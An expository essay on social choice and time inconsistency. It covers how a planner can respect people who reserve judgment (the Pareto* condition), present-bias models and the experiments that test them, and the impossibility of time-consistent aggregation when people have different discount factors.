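Someone who declines to rank two options still reveals that they find neither at least as good as the other. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, turn this into a second unanimity condition, which they call Pareto*. If nobody finds one option at least as good as another, the planner must not do so either. When everyone's preferences are complete, this means the planner must share any strict preference that everyone has, but the condition demands more when some preferences are incomplete. Neither Ann nor Bob finds y at least as good as x, so an officer who picks y because of Ann's tick violates the condition.

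Treating Ann as indifferent also breaks it, though not on this pair. Suppose an application for flat x succeeds nine times in ten, and otherwise the couple get a damp basement worth −1 to Bob and −1 under both of Ann's functions. Bob slightly prefers applying for x (0.08) to taking y for certain (0), and Ann cannot rank the two. An officer who treats her as indifferent between the flats scores the application at 0.43 and flat y at 0.5, and so takes y, though neither Bob nor Ann finds y at least as good as applying. An officer who recorded a tick for x makes the opposite mistake if applications succeed only two times in three. Bob then prefers y (0 against −0.2) and Ann still cannot rank the two, but this officer scores the application at about 0.13 and applies.

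Kurata and Nakamura prove that a planner obeys Pareto* exactly when, for every way of picking one utility function from each person, the planner's set contains some weighted sum of the functions picked. The proof assumes that there is at least one pair of outcomes that everyone's functions all rank the same way, as Ann's and Bob's do with the garden flat and the basement. Under Danan and colleagues' theorem, the planner may use only such sums. A planner who accepts both conditions therefore cannot add views that nobody holds or discard views that people do hold. If a hundred people were all torn between the flats exactly as Ann is, ordinary unanimity would let a planner rank x above y for all of them, but under Pareto* the planner would have to be torn too.

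The proof shows that a planner who leaves out some combination of functions violates Pareto*. Each utility function is a list of numbers, one for each outcome, so it can be pictured as a direction in space. The weighted sums of the omitted combination form one cone, and the planner's own functions form another. The cones have no direction in common, so a flat surface fits between them. The tilt of that surface gives one number for each outcome. Kurata and Nakamura start from a gamble in which all outcomes are equally likely and use these numbers to make some outcomes more likely and others less. The new gamble is better under every function in the omitted combination and no better under any of the planner's. Nobody then finds the original gamble at least as good as the new one, but the planner does, which violates Pareto*. The application with a 90 per cent chance and the certainty of flat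 y are such a pair.

Planners who must rank everything will find Pareto* hard to satisfy. If neither Ann nor Bob could rank x and y, the officer would violate it by putting either flat first or by calling them equal. In the example as it stands, Bob's own ranking is the only complete ranking of the flats, the basement and the gambles between them that satisfies the condition. This is because the weighted sums of Bob's function with Ann's garden function and the weighted sums of Bob's function with her sister function share only the sum in which Ann's weight is zero. Kurata and Nakamura introduced the condition so that planners would stop ignoring people who reserve judgment, but here an officer who must rank everything can satisfy it only by ignoring Ann.

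### When the gap is about the odds

An officer who may leave options unranked can obey Pareto* and still give both Ann and Bob some weight. This is no longer possible when the gaps in people's preferences come from uncertainty about probabilities, as in Bewley's model. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) illustrates the problem with two politicians, here called Carla and Dev, who are considering a reform. If trade grows, the reform is worth 30 to Carla and −70 to Dev. If trade shrinks, it is worth −70 to Carla and 30 to Dev. The status quo is worth 0 to both. Each thinks the chance of growth could be anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

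At a probability of 80 per cent, Carla expects to gain 10 from the reform, and at 20 per cent, Dev does. Neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform, so under Pareto* the planner must not either. But the reform leaves the two of them worse off by 40 in total whatever happens to trade, so a planner who weights them equally will prefer the status quo at every probability.

Economists call such an agreement spurious unanimity, because a disagreement about what is good and a disagreement about what is likely cancel out. In effect, Carla and Dev are betting 50 against each other on trade and paying a fee of 20 each. Unequal weights do not solve the problem. If the planner counts Carla twice as heavily as Dev, a bet in which her stake is half of his cancels out in the weighted sum, and only the fees remain. Assuming that each person cares about something to which everyone else is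 indifferent, Kurata and Nakamura show how to construct such a bet for any two people with positive weights, with a fee small enough that each of them still expects to gain at some probability they find plausible. The planner can then avoid the problem only by giving all the weight to one person's tastes, or by counting only people who share one exact probability, since no bet can attract both sides when they agree on the odds. The problem cannot arise for Ann and Bob, because they know the odds of an application. If applying is better under one of Ann's functions and under Bob's, it is also better under the weighted sum of the two.

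Ordinary unanimity also causes trouble here, but less. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon showed in 2016 that a planner can give everyone some weight only if at least one probability is plausible to all of them. Carla and Dev easily meet that condition. But people may find some probabilities more plausible than others, and Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves that the planner must then ignore someone unless they all share a most plausible probability. If Carla's was 50 per cent and Dev's was 51, the planner would have to give one of them no weight, even if each found the other's figure almost as plausible.

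Nakamura's proof uses a bet that affects only one person. Suppose the planner takes some probability more seriously than Carla does, after allowing for her weight. Then Carla finds some bet at least as good as a sure outcome, the planner does not, and everyone else is indifferent between the two. Unanimity requires the planner to find the bet at least as good too, which is a contradiction. The planner must therefore be at least as sceptical of every probability as each person it counts. Since the planner must find some probability most plausible, everyone it counts must find that one most plausible too.

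It matters, then, whether people have gaps in their preferences because their tastes are unsettled or because they are unsure of the odds. Most of the participants who declared gaps in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment seem to have had unsettled tastes, which a planner can respect without singling anyone out. Climate policy, which Kurata and Nakamura mention, is harder because people disagree about both the odds and the aims.

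### Conditions that leave room for everyone

To keep the planner from following only one person's tastes, Kurata and Nakamura apply Pareto* only where people rank all the relevant outcomes the same way. Carla and Dev want opposite things from the reform, so their agreement no longer counts. The planner can then weight everyone's tastes, but it still must not disregard people's views of the odds. Whichever plausible probability we pick from each person, the planner must find some weighted average of those probabilities plausible.

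Suppose Carla and Dev each gain 30 from the reform if trade grows and lose 70 if it shrinks, so they break even at a 70 per cent chance of growth. Carla thinks the chance is between 60 and 80 per cent, and Dev thinks it is between 20 and 30. Neither finds the reform at least as good as the status quo, because each person's range includes probabilities below 70 per cent, at which the reform is an expected loss. A planner who used only Carla's most optimistic figure, 80 per cent, would favour the reform and break the restricted condition.

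The second weakening works even when tastes differ. It counts an agreement only if people still agree when they judge the options by each other's probabilities as well as their own. Carla and Dev's agreement fails this test because no single probability makes the reform good for both of them. People with milder differences in taste can still agree under the test, and it leads to the same rules for combining tastes and probabilities as the first weakening.

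Neither weakening guarantees the planner a complete ranking. One is possible if a single probability lies within the span of people's estimates, whichever figure each person picks from their own range. Oddly, this can hold when people's views are far apart and fail when they share the same wide range. If Carla says 60 to 80 per cent and Dev says 20 to 30, any figure from 30 to 60 lies between their estimates whichever values they pick, so the planner can settle on 45. If both say 20 to 80, no figure works, because they might both pick 20 or both pick 80.

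A planner who must choose can also keep the incomplete ranking as a record of what people's preferences support, and add a separate rule for the pairs it leaves unranked. One rule, in the literature that Kurata and Nakamura review, ranks options by their lowest expected utility over all plausible probabilities. The resulting complete ranking does not satisfy even the weakened Pareto*, but the planner can construct such a ranking whatever people's views are. If the housing officer applies the same idea to Ann's two utility functions, flat x has a lowest total of 0.2 and flat y has a lowest total of 0, so the couple get flat x, with the garden. Treating Ann as indifferent would have led to the same flat. But this officer has not recorded a preference that Ann lacks, and can drop one of her functions and recalculate if she later decides she would rather live near her sister.

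## Work put off: experiments on plans that change

Ann couldn't rank the two flats because she had two utility functions at once. Someone who can rank every option at any moment can still cause a planner similar trouble if their ranking changes as the date approaches. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who chooses the best plan for the years ahead and remains free to reconsider it. He found that they generally would not keep to the plan, even if everything turned out as they expected.

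Strotz distinguished two reasons for giving a future date extra weight. He might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, or because it is soon. Only the second weight changes as the date approaches. If he weights dates by how near they are, he will keep to his plan only if the relative weight of any two dates stays the same as both approach. In Strotz's example, the weight of 1957 relative to 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. If D(n) is the weight on something n years away, the ratio of D(n + 1) to D(n) must therefore be the same for every n. Only exponential discounting, which has a constant rate, meets this condition.

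Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, proves a more general version, where the discount rate can vary with the date of consumption but not with the date of decision. For example, a person may discount steeply across the year they retire, as long as they discount that year just as steeply whenever they make the decision.

### The present-bias model

The most widely used model of present bias adds one number to exponential discounting. In the version that David Laibson introduced in 1997, which *Temptation* (2024) sets beside the constant-rate formula, a person at time t values a plan at

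Uₜ = u(xₜ) + β[δu(xₜ₊₁) + δ²u(xₜ₊₂) + …]

Here u(xₜ) is the utility of what happens now. Each later utility is multiplied by δ once for each period of delay, and once by β. If β is 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. If β is below 1, the person applies an extra discount to everything later, however soon it comes.

Suppose someone with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1 must do a job that takes 10 units of effort in week 1 or 12 units in week 2.

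| | Weight on 10 units in week 1 | Weight on 12 units in week 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding a week ahead | 7 | 8.4 | Week 1 |
| Deciding in week 1 | 10 | 8.4 | Week 2 |

A week ahead, both jobs are in the future and β discounts them equally, so the person plans to do the shorter one. When week 1 comes, β discounts only the later job, so the person postpones the work.

People who don't know they are present-biased are called naive, as in *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017), and those who know are called sophisticated. A naive person expects to do the job in week 1, just as they might sign a gym contract expecting to go. Strotz described two strategies for a sophisticated person. They can commit in advance, as he did by taking his salary in twelve monthly instalments instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest. If they can't commit, they can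 choose the best plan among those they expect to follow.

### Greek letters and Tetris

Most early experiments on present bias offered people money at different dates, which is a poor test of the model. Someone who takes $50 today need not spend it today, and anyone who can borrow and save should choose by comparing the experimenter's interest rate with the bank's. People may also take the earlier payment because they doubt that the later one will arrive. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) therefore tested the model with tedious work, which participants could neither borrow nor save.

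Participants at the University of California, Berkeley, signed up for seven weeks of work on two jobs, transcribing rows of blurry Greek letters and clearing lines in the video game Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute. In Week 1, they divided tasks between Week 2 and Week 3 at five exchange rates, with each Week 2 task replacing between half a task and one and a half tasks in Week 3. In Week 2, they made the same decisions again without seeing their earlier answers. A computer then picked one decision at random for them to carry out, with a 90% chance of choosing from the Week 2 answers.

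Everyone who finished received $100 in Week 7 regardless of how they had divided the work, so their choices affected only when they did it. Each week, participants completed ten tasks of each job before making any decisions, so the tedium was equally fresh in their minds each time.

Of the 102 people who signed up, 90 finished, and the main analysis covers 80 of them. They assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to Week 2 when deciding in advance, but only 24.1, about 9 per cent fewer, when Week 2 came.

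To estimate β from this drop, Augenblick and colleagues used people's responses to the different exchange rates to infer how quickly extra tasks become more tiresome. They estimated a β of 0.89 for work and a δ of almost exactly 1. By their estimates, someone with those values who could trade tasks one for one would plan 25 for each week, then cut the first week's share to 21 or 22 when the day came.

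The same people showed much less present bias when they divided $20 between dates three or six weeks apart, even though the experimenters paid the immediate share in cash on the spot. Augenblick and colleagues estimated a β of 0.97 from all the money choices, and 0.99 from those with three-week delays, which they could not distinguish from 1. They classed 56 per cent of participants as present-biased about work, while another 29 per cent took on more work when the day came than they had planned. Only 33 per cent were present-biased about money. A person's β for money was almost uncorrelated with their β for work, so a planner could not have used the money choices to find the procrastinators.

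### Choosing to be bound

In Week 4, participants began a second round of the experiment. They could choose whether their advance plan or the answers they would give on the day had a 90 per cent chance of counting. When neither option carried a payment, 47 of the 80 favoured the plan.

By itself, this is weak evidence that people want commitment, because 80 people tossing fair coins would split at least that unevenly about one time in seven. Participants also had no strong feelings about the choice. When either commitment or flexibility came with an extra 25 cents, about nine in ten chose it. However, the typical change of mind had moved only about two minutes of work from one week to the next, so 25 cents may have been a high price for either option.

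The better evidence is that the people who chose commitment were mostly those who had needed it. In the first round they had cut their Week 2 work by 3.6 tasks on average, against 0.9 for the others, and their estimated β was 0.84, against 0.97. The link is not very robust, though. When Augenblick and colleagues labelled everyone with a β below 0.99 as present-biased, the label did not predict who would commit, but a stricter cut-off did.

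The link matters because other explanations for the postponed work don't predict it. People who cut their work because the tasks were harder than they had expected, or because they were unsure how busy they would be, should have wanted to stay flexible. Augenblick and colleagues also checked some of these explanations directly. Participants had about eight hours left on average when they revised their plans, so few were short of time. Random slips are also unlikely to account for everything, since a participant who postponed work in the first round was 58 per cent more likely than others to do so in the second. However, the experimenters could not see what people did outside the experiment, and some may have put off chores to make time for the tasks.

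### What the pooled estimates show

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, pooled 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. All the studies used the method of the Berkeley experiment, in which people divide a total between two dates at several exchange rates. The average is 0.99 if we assume that every study measures the same β and give the most precise studies the most weight. Imai and colleagues prefer a model that lets β differ between studies, and it gives an average of 0.95.

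The overall average is 0.95, but depending on the model, it is 0.98 or 0.99 for money and 0.88 or 0.91 for effort. The effort figures come from only 24 estimates in nine studies, however, and researchers who expected to find present bias may have been slower to report results that showed none.

A meta-analyst can check for selective reporting by looking at the imprecise studies. Their estimates should miss the true β by wide margins in both directions, so if most of them are low, some high estimates have probably gone unreported. One correction fits a line through the estimates and extends it to a hypothetical study with no error. For effort, this gives a β of 0.99, which would mean almost no present bias. Two other corrections give 0.90 and 0.93, and Imai and colleagues adopt that range. Extending a line to perfect precision from 24 estimates is risky, but the result makes the size of present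 bias in effort less certain than it appears from the Berkeley experiment alone. In the abstract of the 2021 journal version, Imai and colleagues still name the type of reward as the main source of variation, and add that correcting for selective reporting weakens the difference between reward types.

The results also depend on how soon the "immediate" reward arrives. Money studies found more present bias when they paid it by the end of the session than when they paid it later the same day. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela, in *How Soon is Now?*, tested this with 494 people in Kenya, using a mobile money system that could pay them within moments. They estimated a β between 0.90 and 0.92 when the money arrived straight after the session, and found no present bias when it arrived at the close of the business day. That doesn't explain why the Berkeley students, who also received cash immediately,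 showed so little present bias. People who must live on money as it comes in may treat a payment today as consumption today, and so would respond to money much as others respond to work, but neither experiment tested this.

### Impatience or difficult arithmetic

Many other studies infer present bias from how people value delayed payments. People typically demand a great deal to wait a month but only a little more to wait a further year, a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting. Present bias would produce this pattern, but so would difficulty working out what a delayed payment is worth.

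Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, separated the effect of delay from the difficulty of the valuation by removing the delay. They asked 500 people to value hypothetical payments such as $50 in 12 months. The same people also valued "mirrors" of these payments, such as $50 shrunk 12 times by 4 per cent, with real money paid at once. Each mirror has a correct value. Shrinking $50 once leaves $48, and shrinking it 84 times leaves about $1.60. Participants undervalued payments shrunk a few times and greatly overvalued payments shrunk many times, as if drawn towards the middle of the scale.

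An observer can easily mistake this for present bias. Someone who values the $48 payment at $40 seems to take off an extra sixth simply because the money isn't immediate. Enke and colleagues fitted the present-bias model to the mirrors and got a β of 0.85, although nobody had to wait for anything.

With real delays, people's implied annual discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. In the mirrors, it fell by 4.8 points for each additional 12 steps, 86 per cent as much. People who misjudged a mirror also tended to give a similar answer to the matching delayed payment, with a correlation of 0.34, which is some evidence that the two patterns share a cause.

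Further experiments support the same explanation. Enke and colleagues asked people how sure they were of their valuations and repeated some questions to check their consistency. The discount rate fell only a tenth as much among answers that people were sure of and gave consistently as among the others. Writing the payments or delays as arithmetic problems made the pattern stronger. It also appeared when participants chose between real food-delivery vouchers. The abstract of the 2025 journal version limits the claim to discount rates over money, so the claim doesn't automatically extend to work.

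The clearest way to separate present bias from difficulty is to delay both payments by the same length of time, as in the earlier choice between £100 and £110 a day later. The arithmetic is equally hard whether the extra day's wait starts today or in 30 days, so difficulty alone should produce the same choice. Present bias should make people less patient when the £100 is available today, because only then is one of the payments immediate. Enke and colleagues find that complexity does not distort estimates of β based on this comparison in the way it distorts estimates based on the hyperbolic pattern.

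A second test asks people how long a delay would make a larger payment worth the same as a smaller one now, instead of asking what a delayed payment is worth today. If people's answers drift towards the middle of the scale they are using, the distortion should change direction between the two questions. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) predicts that difficulty will exaggerate hyperbolic discounting when people answer in money and reduce it when they answer in time. The paper does not claim that all hyperbolic discounting is an error of this kind.

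In the Berkeley work experiment, participants twice divided the same tasks between the same two dates, and only their distance from the first date changed. They assigned less work to Week 2 once it arrived. Difficulty in choosing could have made their answers erratic, but it wouldn't explain a shift in that direction. A planner therefore has more reason to believe in a moderate present bias about work than to trust a β inferred from how people value delayed money.

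### Which self should count

Even a planner who knows someone's β exactly must still choose a welfare criterion, a rule for judging when one option is better for a person than another. The long-run criterion sets β to 1 and judges the plan by the rest of the formula, so the person in the example should do the 10 units in week 1. Strotz made an early proposal of this kind: he would trust a person to decide how much to save and spend for the rest of their life, provided that the decision took effect only a couple of years later.

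One argument for the long-run criterion is that the person agrees with it almost all the time. Beforehand, they want to do the shorter job, and once they face the longer one they will probably wish they had done the shorter one. They disagree only in week 1. But that is also the only time when the shorter job requires any effort from them. Choosing it at any other time is like assigning work to somebody else, which people find easier.

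Strotz took this objection seriously. He wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals" and compared them to a family of brothers, in which the eldest controls the income from an estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next takes over, with his own favourites. The family has no single set of wishes for a planner to follow, and Strotz concluded that the same difficulty arises in respecting one person's wishes over time. He offered his proposal partly for practical reasons and did not claim to have resolved the difficulty.

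Present bias may not be an error. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that a truly forward-looking person is necessarily inconsistent over time, because they care about their overall well-being at every future date, not just the pleasure they will feel on that date.

Suppose someone gives tomorrow's well-being a weight of 0.4, the next day's 0.4², or 0.16, and so on. Tomorrow's pleasure then counts for 0.4. The next day's pleasure counts for 0.16 directly, plus 0.4 × 0.4 because looking forward to it raises tomorrow's well-being, for a total of 0.32. By the same reasoning, pleasure on the third day counts for 0.256. The first day of waiting therefore reduces the weight by 60 per cent and each later day reduces what remains by 20 per cent, as in the present-bias model with a β of 0.5 and a δ of 0.8. A planner who set this person's β to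 1 would overrule a coherent concern for the future.

The planner doesn't always have to choose between the long-run criterion and what the person wants in week 1. With a β of 0.7, the two conflict in the example only if waiting a week raises the effort from 10 to less than about 14.3. With the Berkeley average of 0.89, the limit is about 11.2. If waiting would raise the effort above the limit, the person wants to start in week 1 too.

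Repeated postponement can also end the disagreement between a person's earlier and later selves. Suppose the job grows by a fifth each week, from 10 units to 12 and then to 14.4. A naive person with a β of 0.7 puts it off in week 1, expecting to do it in week 2. In week 2 they compare 12 units now with 0.7 × 14.4, or about 10.1, and put it off again. But in week 1 they would also have given the 14.4 units a weight of 10.1, so they would rather have done the 10 units of work immediately than leave the job until week 3. In every later week, they would also have preferred the job done at the start. A planner who prevents the second postponement therefore doesn't have to rank one self above another, and can appeal to the kind of unanimity that Harsanyi required between people.

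The planner has a weaker case for preventing a single postponement. It could instead offer a binding deadline and let the person decide whether to accept it, as Augenblick and colleagues did. That approach helps only people who know they are present-biased, and even they may have good reasons to refuse. Strotz thought people commit themselves less often than his theory suggests because they don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have.

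### Mistaking delay for a taste for leisure

A planner that assumes constant discounting will misread the same behaviour. If it sees only that the person in week 1 chose 12 units of work next week over 10 now, it can explain the choice with δ alone only by concluding that each week of delay reduces the value of everything by at least a sixth. Over 52 weeks, that reduces the value of £10,000 to less than 77p. The planner would decide that this person cares almost nothing about next year's health or savings, when they actually value £10,000 next year at £7,000 today.

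If the planner finds that absurd, it may keep δ at 1 and attribute the delay to a taste for leisure. It supposes that free time this week is worth at least two units of effort more to the person than free time next week, so it grants an extension and expects them to do the job in week 2. When they delay again, it infers that free time has again become unusually valuable to them and grants another extension. The planner thinks each extension helps the person, but they end up with 14.4 units of work. It also sees no reason to offer a binding deadline, because it assumes the person's choices always reflect what they want, so a deadline could only take options away.

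More data on the same kind of choice may not reveal the mistake. *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* shows that, with steady interest rates and a standard utility function, a household that keeps revising its plans can spend the same share of its wealth as one that never does. A planner who saw only their spending could not tell them apart. The paper argues that planners can use the consistent household's preferences to judge what is good for both. By that standard, a public pension with a negative rate of return cannot help either household. A planner using the long-run criterion might disagree if the pension brought the household that revises its plans closer to the saving it had intended.

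A planner that infers a β of 0.85 from people's valuations of delayed payments may make the opposite mistake and impose deadlines on people who only struggled with the arithmetic. It could help them more by calculating the values for them, and Enke and Graeber find that people who are unsure of their own valuations are more likely to follow expert advice. To find out who would benefit from a deadline, the planner should ask people to schedule the same work twice, once in advance and once on the day.

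## A planner for patient and impatient people

A planner can become inconsistent even when everyone it serves keeps to their plans. Ada and Bertha, twins who share a house, each discount the future at a constant rate, so neither revises a plan as its date approaches. But Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. Ada's yearly discount factor is 0.5 and Bertha's is 0.9, so a year's delay halves the value of a benefit for Ada and reduces it by a tenth for Bertha.

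Suppose a planner gives the twins equal weight and can make either a repair worth 10 to each of them this year or a better one worth 14 to each next year. Ada prefers the first, because 14 next year is worth only 7 to her now. Bertha prefers the second, which is worth 12.6 to her now. The planner averages their valuations, gets 10 for the first repair and 9.8 for the second, and makes the first.

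Suppose both repairs are a year further off. Ada still prefers the earlier one (5 against 3.5) and Bertha still prefers the later one (9 against 11.34). But the averages are 7 and 7.42, so the planner decides to wait for the better repair. A year later the averages are 10 and 9.8 again, and the planner switches to the earlier repair, though neither twin has changed her ranking.

| Years of delay | Weight for Ada | Weight for Bertha | Planner's average | Bertha's share of the total |
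|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.427 | 85% |

The planner's average falls by 30 per cent in the first year, 24 per cent in the second and 19 per cent in the third, and the yearly fall gradually approaches Bertha's 10 per cent. Ada cares so little about distant years that Bertha's valuations soon dominate the average. For a benefit ten years away, Bertha's weight is about 357 times Ada's. The planner therefore plans the distant future almost exactly as Bertha would, but Ada's wishes count equally again when each of those years arrives.

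An observer who saw only the planner's decisions could mistake the household for one present-biased person. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) consider a large population whose discount factors are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average weight on a benefit t years away is 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting, though nobody in the population discounts hyperbolically. An economist who fits a single set of preferences to average behaviour could therefore find a present bias that no individual has. Averaging across people cannot explain the Berkeley work experiment, where individual participants revised their own plans, unless each person is more like a group. Jackson and Yariv suggest that one person may be balancing several motives that differ in patience.

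*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows how much a person can lose this way. Someone values play at 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work at 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. If the two values are added, a life of work is worth 3, and a day of play followed by a life of work is worth 3.2, so the best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the calculation is the same every morning, so the person never starts work and ends up with a life of play, which is worth only 1.

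### The theorem

A planner might hope to avoid the problem by combining people's preferences in some other way. Jackson and Yariv prove that no other way works under the following conditions:

- Everyone evaluates the same stream of consumption, such as the upkeep of a shared house or a government's yearly budget.
- Each person adds up the utility of every year, discounted at their own constant rate. People may also differ in how much they enjoy a given year's consumption.
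- The planner scores streams with a smooth utility function and respects unanimity, so it prefers any stream that everyone prefers.
- The planner is time-consistent, which for Jackson and Yariv means that adding the same year to the front of two streams never changes their order, and that years in which two streams are identical make no difference to it.

Such a planner must use the discount factor of one member of the group. If no two members have the same factor, the planner must also rank all streams as that person does. Jackson and Yariv call this planner a dictator, although it adopts one person's preferences rather than imposing its own. It may follow the most patient person in one household and the least patient in another, but it can never give weight to two people with different discount factors at once.

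The proof starts from a 1960 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a time-consistent planner must have a constant discount factor. That factor can't be higher than everyone's. A planner with a factor of 0.95 would value 10.8 next year at 10.26 and choose it over 10 this year, but Bertha values it at only 9.72 and Ada at 5.4, so both would prefer the 10. If the planner's factor were lower than everyone's, it could choose a benefit this year when everyone would prefer a larger one next year.

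A compromise such as 0.7 looks safer, but it fails too. Suppose the twins could gain 48 this year and 100 in two years by giving up 140 next year. Someone with a discount factor of δ values this change at

48 − 140δ + 100δ²

At Ada's discount factor of 0.5 and at Bertha's of 0.9, this comes to 3, so both want the change. At 0.7 it comes to −1, so the planner refuses. The expression is positive below 0.6 and above 0.8 but negative in between. Ada wants the change for the gain this year and Bertha for the gain in two years, but for someone of intermediate patience, the loss next year outweighs the two gains combined. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct a similar change for any group and any discount factor that none of its members has. The change must involve at least three dates, because with only two the expression would be a straight line, which cannot be positive at both ends and negative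 in the middle.

If the planner instead uses the averaged weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.53, it values the change at 3 and agrees with the twins. But those weights also led it to abandon the better repair. Considering only whoever is worse off doesn't help either. If the twins benefit equally in every year, Ada's discounted total is always lower, so a planner who maximised the lower total would just follow Ada's preferences.

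### Putting it to a vote

If the sisters vote, delaying two options by the same amount never changes the result, because it never changes how a consistent person ranks them. But voting can produce a circle, in which every option loses to another. Suppose a third sister, Cleo, has a discount factor of 0.7, and the three vote on whether to keep their present plan or change it in one of two ways.

| | This year | Next year | In two years | Value to Ada | Value to Cleo | Value to Bertha |
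|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First change | +48 | −140 | +100 | +3 | −1 | +3 |
| Second change | +58 | −140 | +80 | +8 | −0.8 | −3.2 |

Ada and Bertha outvote Cleo to adopt the first change. Ada and Cleo then outvote Bertha to replace it with the second, and Cleo and Bertha outvote Ada to return to the present plan. Cleo has the middle discount factor, but the group doesn't follow her ranking, since she loses the first vote.

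Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting produces such circles for some streams unless more than half of the voters have the same discount factor. The published version of the theorem paper, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2015), extends the conclusion to non-dictatorial voting methods in general. According to slides from a 2012 talk by Jackson and Yariv, groups of three in the laboratory voted in circles 80 to 100 per cent as often as they would have if everyone had voted selfishly.

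A planner can keep votes from going in circles by restricting the options so that any two differ only by a shift of benefits either towards the present or towards the future. The voter with the middle discount factor then decides every vote. However, the sisters would have to give up options like the first change, which moves some of next year's benefits earlier and some later.

### Choosing for others in the laboratory

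The theorem leaves open how people actually decide for others. In an experiment reported in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), 60 participants in Los Angeles each made 38 choices on behalf of groups of three. To control how patient the group members were, the experimenters replaced delay with coloured tokens, so nobody had to wait. A blue token, worth one cent, stood for consumption now. A red token, worth δ cents, stood for consumption a period later, and a grey token was worth δ² cents. In the main sessions, participants saw only the resulting payoffs. Choices were much the same in additional sessions that showed the tokens and discount factors.

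After every round, the computer paired participants at random and gave each a role in the group. They received whatever their partner had chosen for that role, so their own choices affected only someone else's pay. They earned $39 on average, plus $5 for turning up.

In one pair of choices, the first member had a discount factor of 0.2, the second had 0.9, and the third received 80 whatever happened.

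| | First member | Second member | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 tokens after one period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens after two periods | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

A participant who wanted the largest total would take the 105 tokens in the first choice and the 160 in the second, and more than a third of participants did. Someone who cared mainly about equality would take the 105 both times.

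Across all choices of this kind, three quarters of participants were present-biased, only one participant was consistent, and the rest were either future-biased or inconsistent in both directions. Just under a third chose like pure utilitarians, considering only the total payoff. The others also avoided unequal payoffs, though most accepted a smaller total only when it reduced inequality substantially.

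These results suggest that people who decide for others roughly add up benefits, as the utilitarian planner does. They are weaker evidence of how people treat time, because a participant who saw only the payoffs could reverse direction just by picking the larger total twice. Participants also never revisited an earlier decision to see whether they still agreed with it.

### Fixing the weights at a date

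Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, raise that last objection to the experiment, and a related one to the theorem. They separate three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Time consistency: if the planner decides this year to wait for the better repair, it still wants to wait next year.
- Stationarity: judged from a single date, pushing both repairs back by a year does not change their order.
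- Time invariance: the planner ranks 10 now against 14 a year later in the same way whatever the calendar date.

Any two of these properties imply the third. Someone who discounts at a constant rate, as each twin does, has all three. A planner that gives weight to both twins cannot be stationary, so it must give up either time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv build time invariance into their definition of a consistent planner, so they conclude that the planner must give up time consistency.

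Millner and Heal keep it by letting the weights change with the calendar. If person i starts with a weight of wᵢ(0), their weight t years later must be

wᵢ(t) = wᵢ(0)δᵢᵗ ÷ [w₁(0)δ₁ᵗ + w₂(0)δ₂ᵗ + …]

After one year, Ada's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.36 and Bertha's rises to about 0.64. The planner now values the better repair at 14 × (0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.9), or about 10.6, and waits for it as planned.

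The drawback is that Ada's weight keeps shrinking, to about 0.3 per cent after ten years, though she cares as much as Bertha does about what happens that year. Millner and Heal answer that the planner may be treating the twins equally over their whole lives. Counting each twin's utility from the starting date with a fixed weight leads to exactly the same decisions as the shrinking weights. We can't tell from Ada's choices whether this is the right way to measure her welfare, because what she has already enjoyed no longer affects what she chooses.

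The twins are Millner and Heal's example. They inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives each of them half. Ten years later Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A time-invariant planner would now divide the remaining money equally again, taking some of Bertha's savings to buy Ada more fast cars. Most people would find that unfair to Bertha, and Millner and Heal conclude that time consistency matters more than time invariance here.

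Millner and Heal take a different view of a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. Each generation contains people who want to use the oil quickly and people who want to save it, and those alive at the time decide. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes such decisions better, since the people who made the first plan are no longer there to defend it. They add that this does not make it the right standard.

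The inheritance also has an obvious starting date, which a shared house may not have. If the planner sets equal weights in the year the twins move in, Ada will have hardly any say ten years later, but if it sets them in the year the roof leaks, she will have half. Someone has to choose the date, and that choice determines how much each twin counts afterwards.

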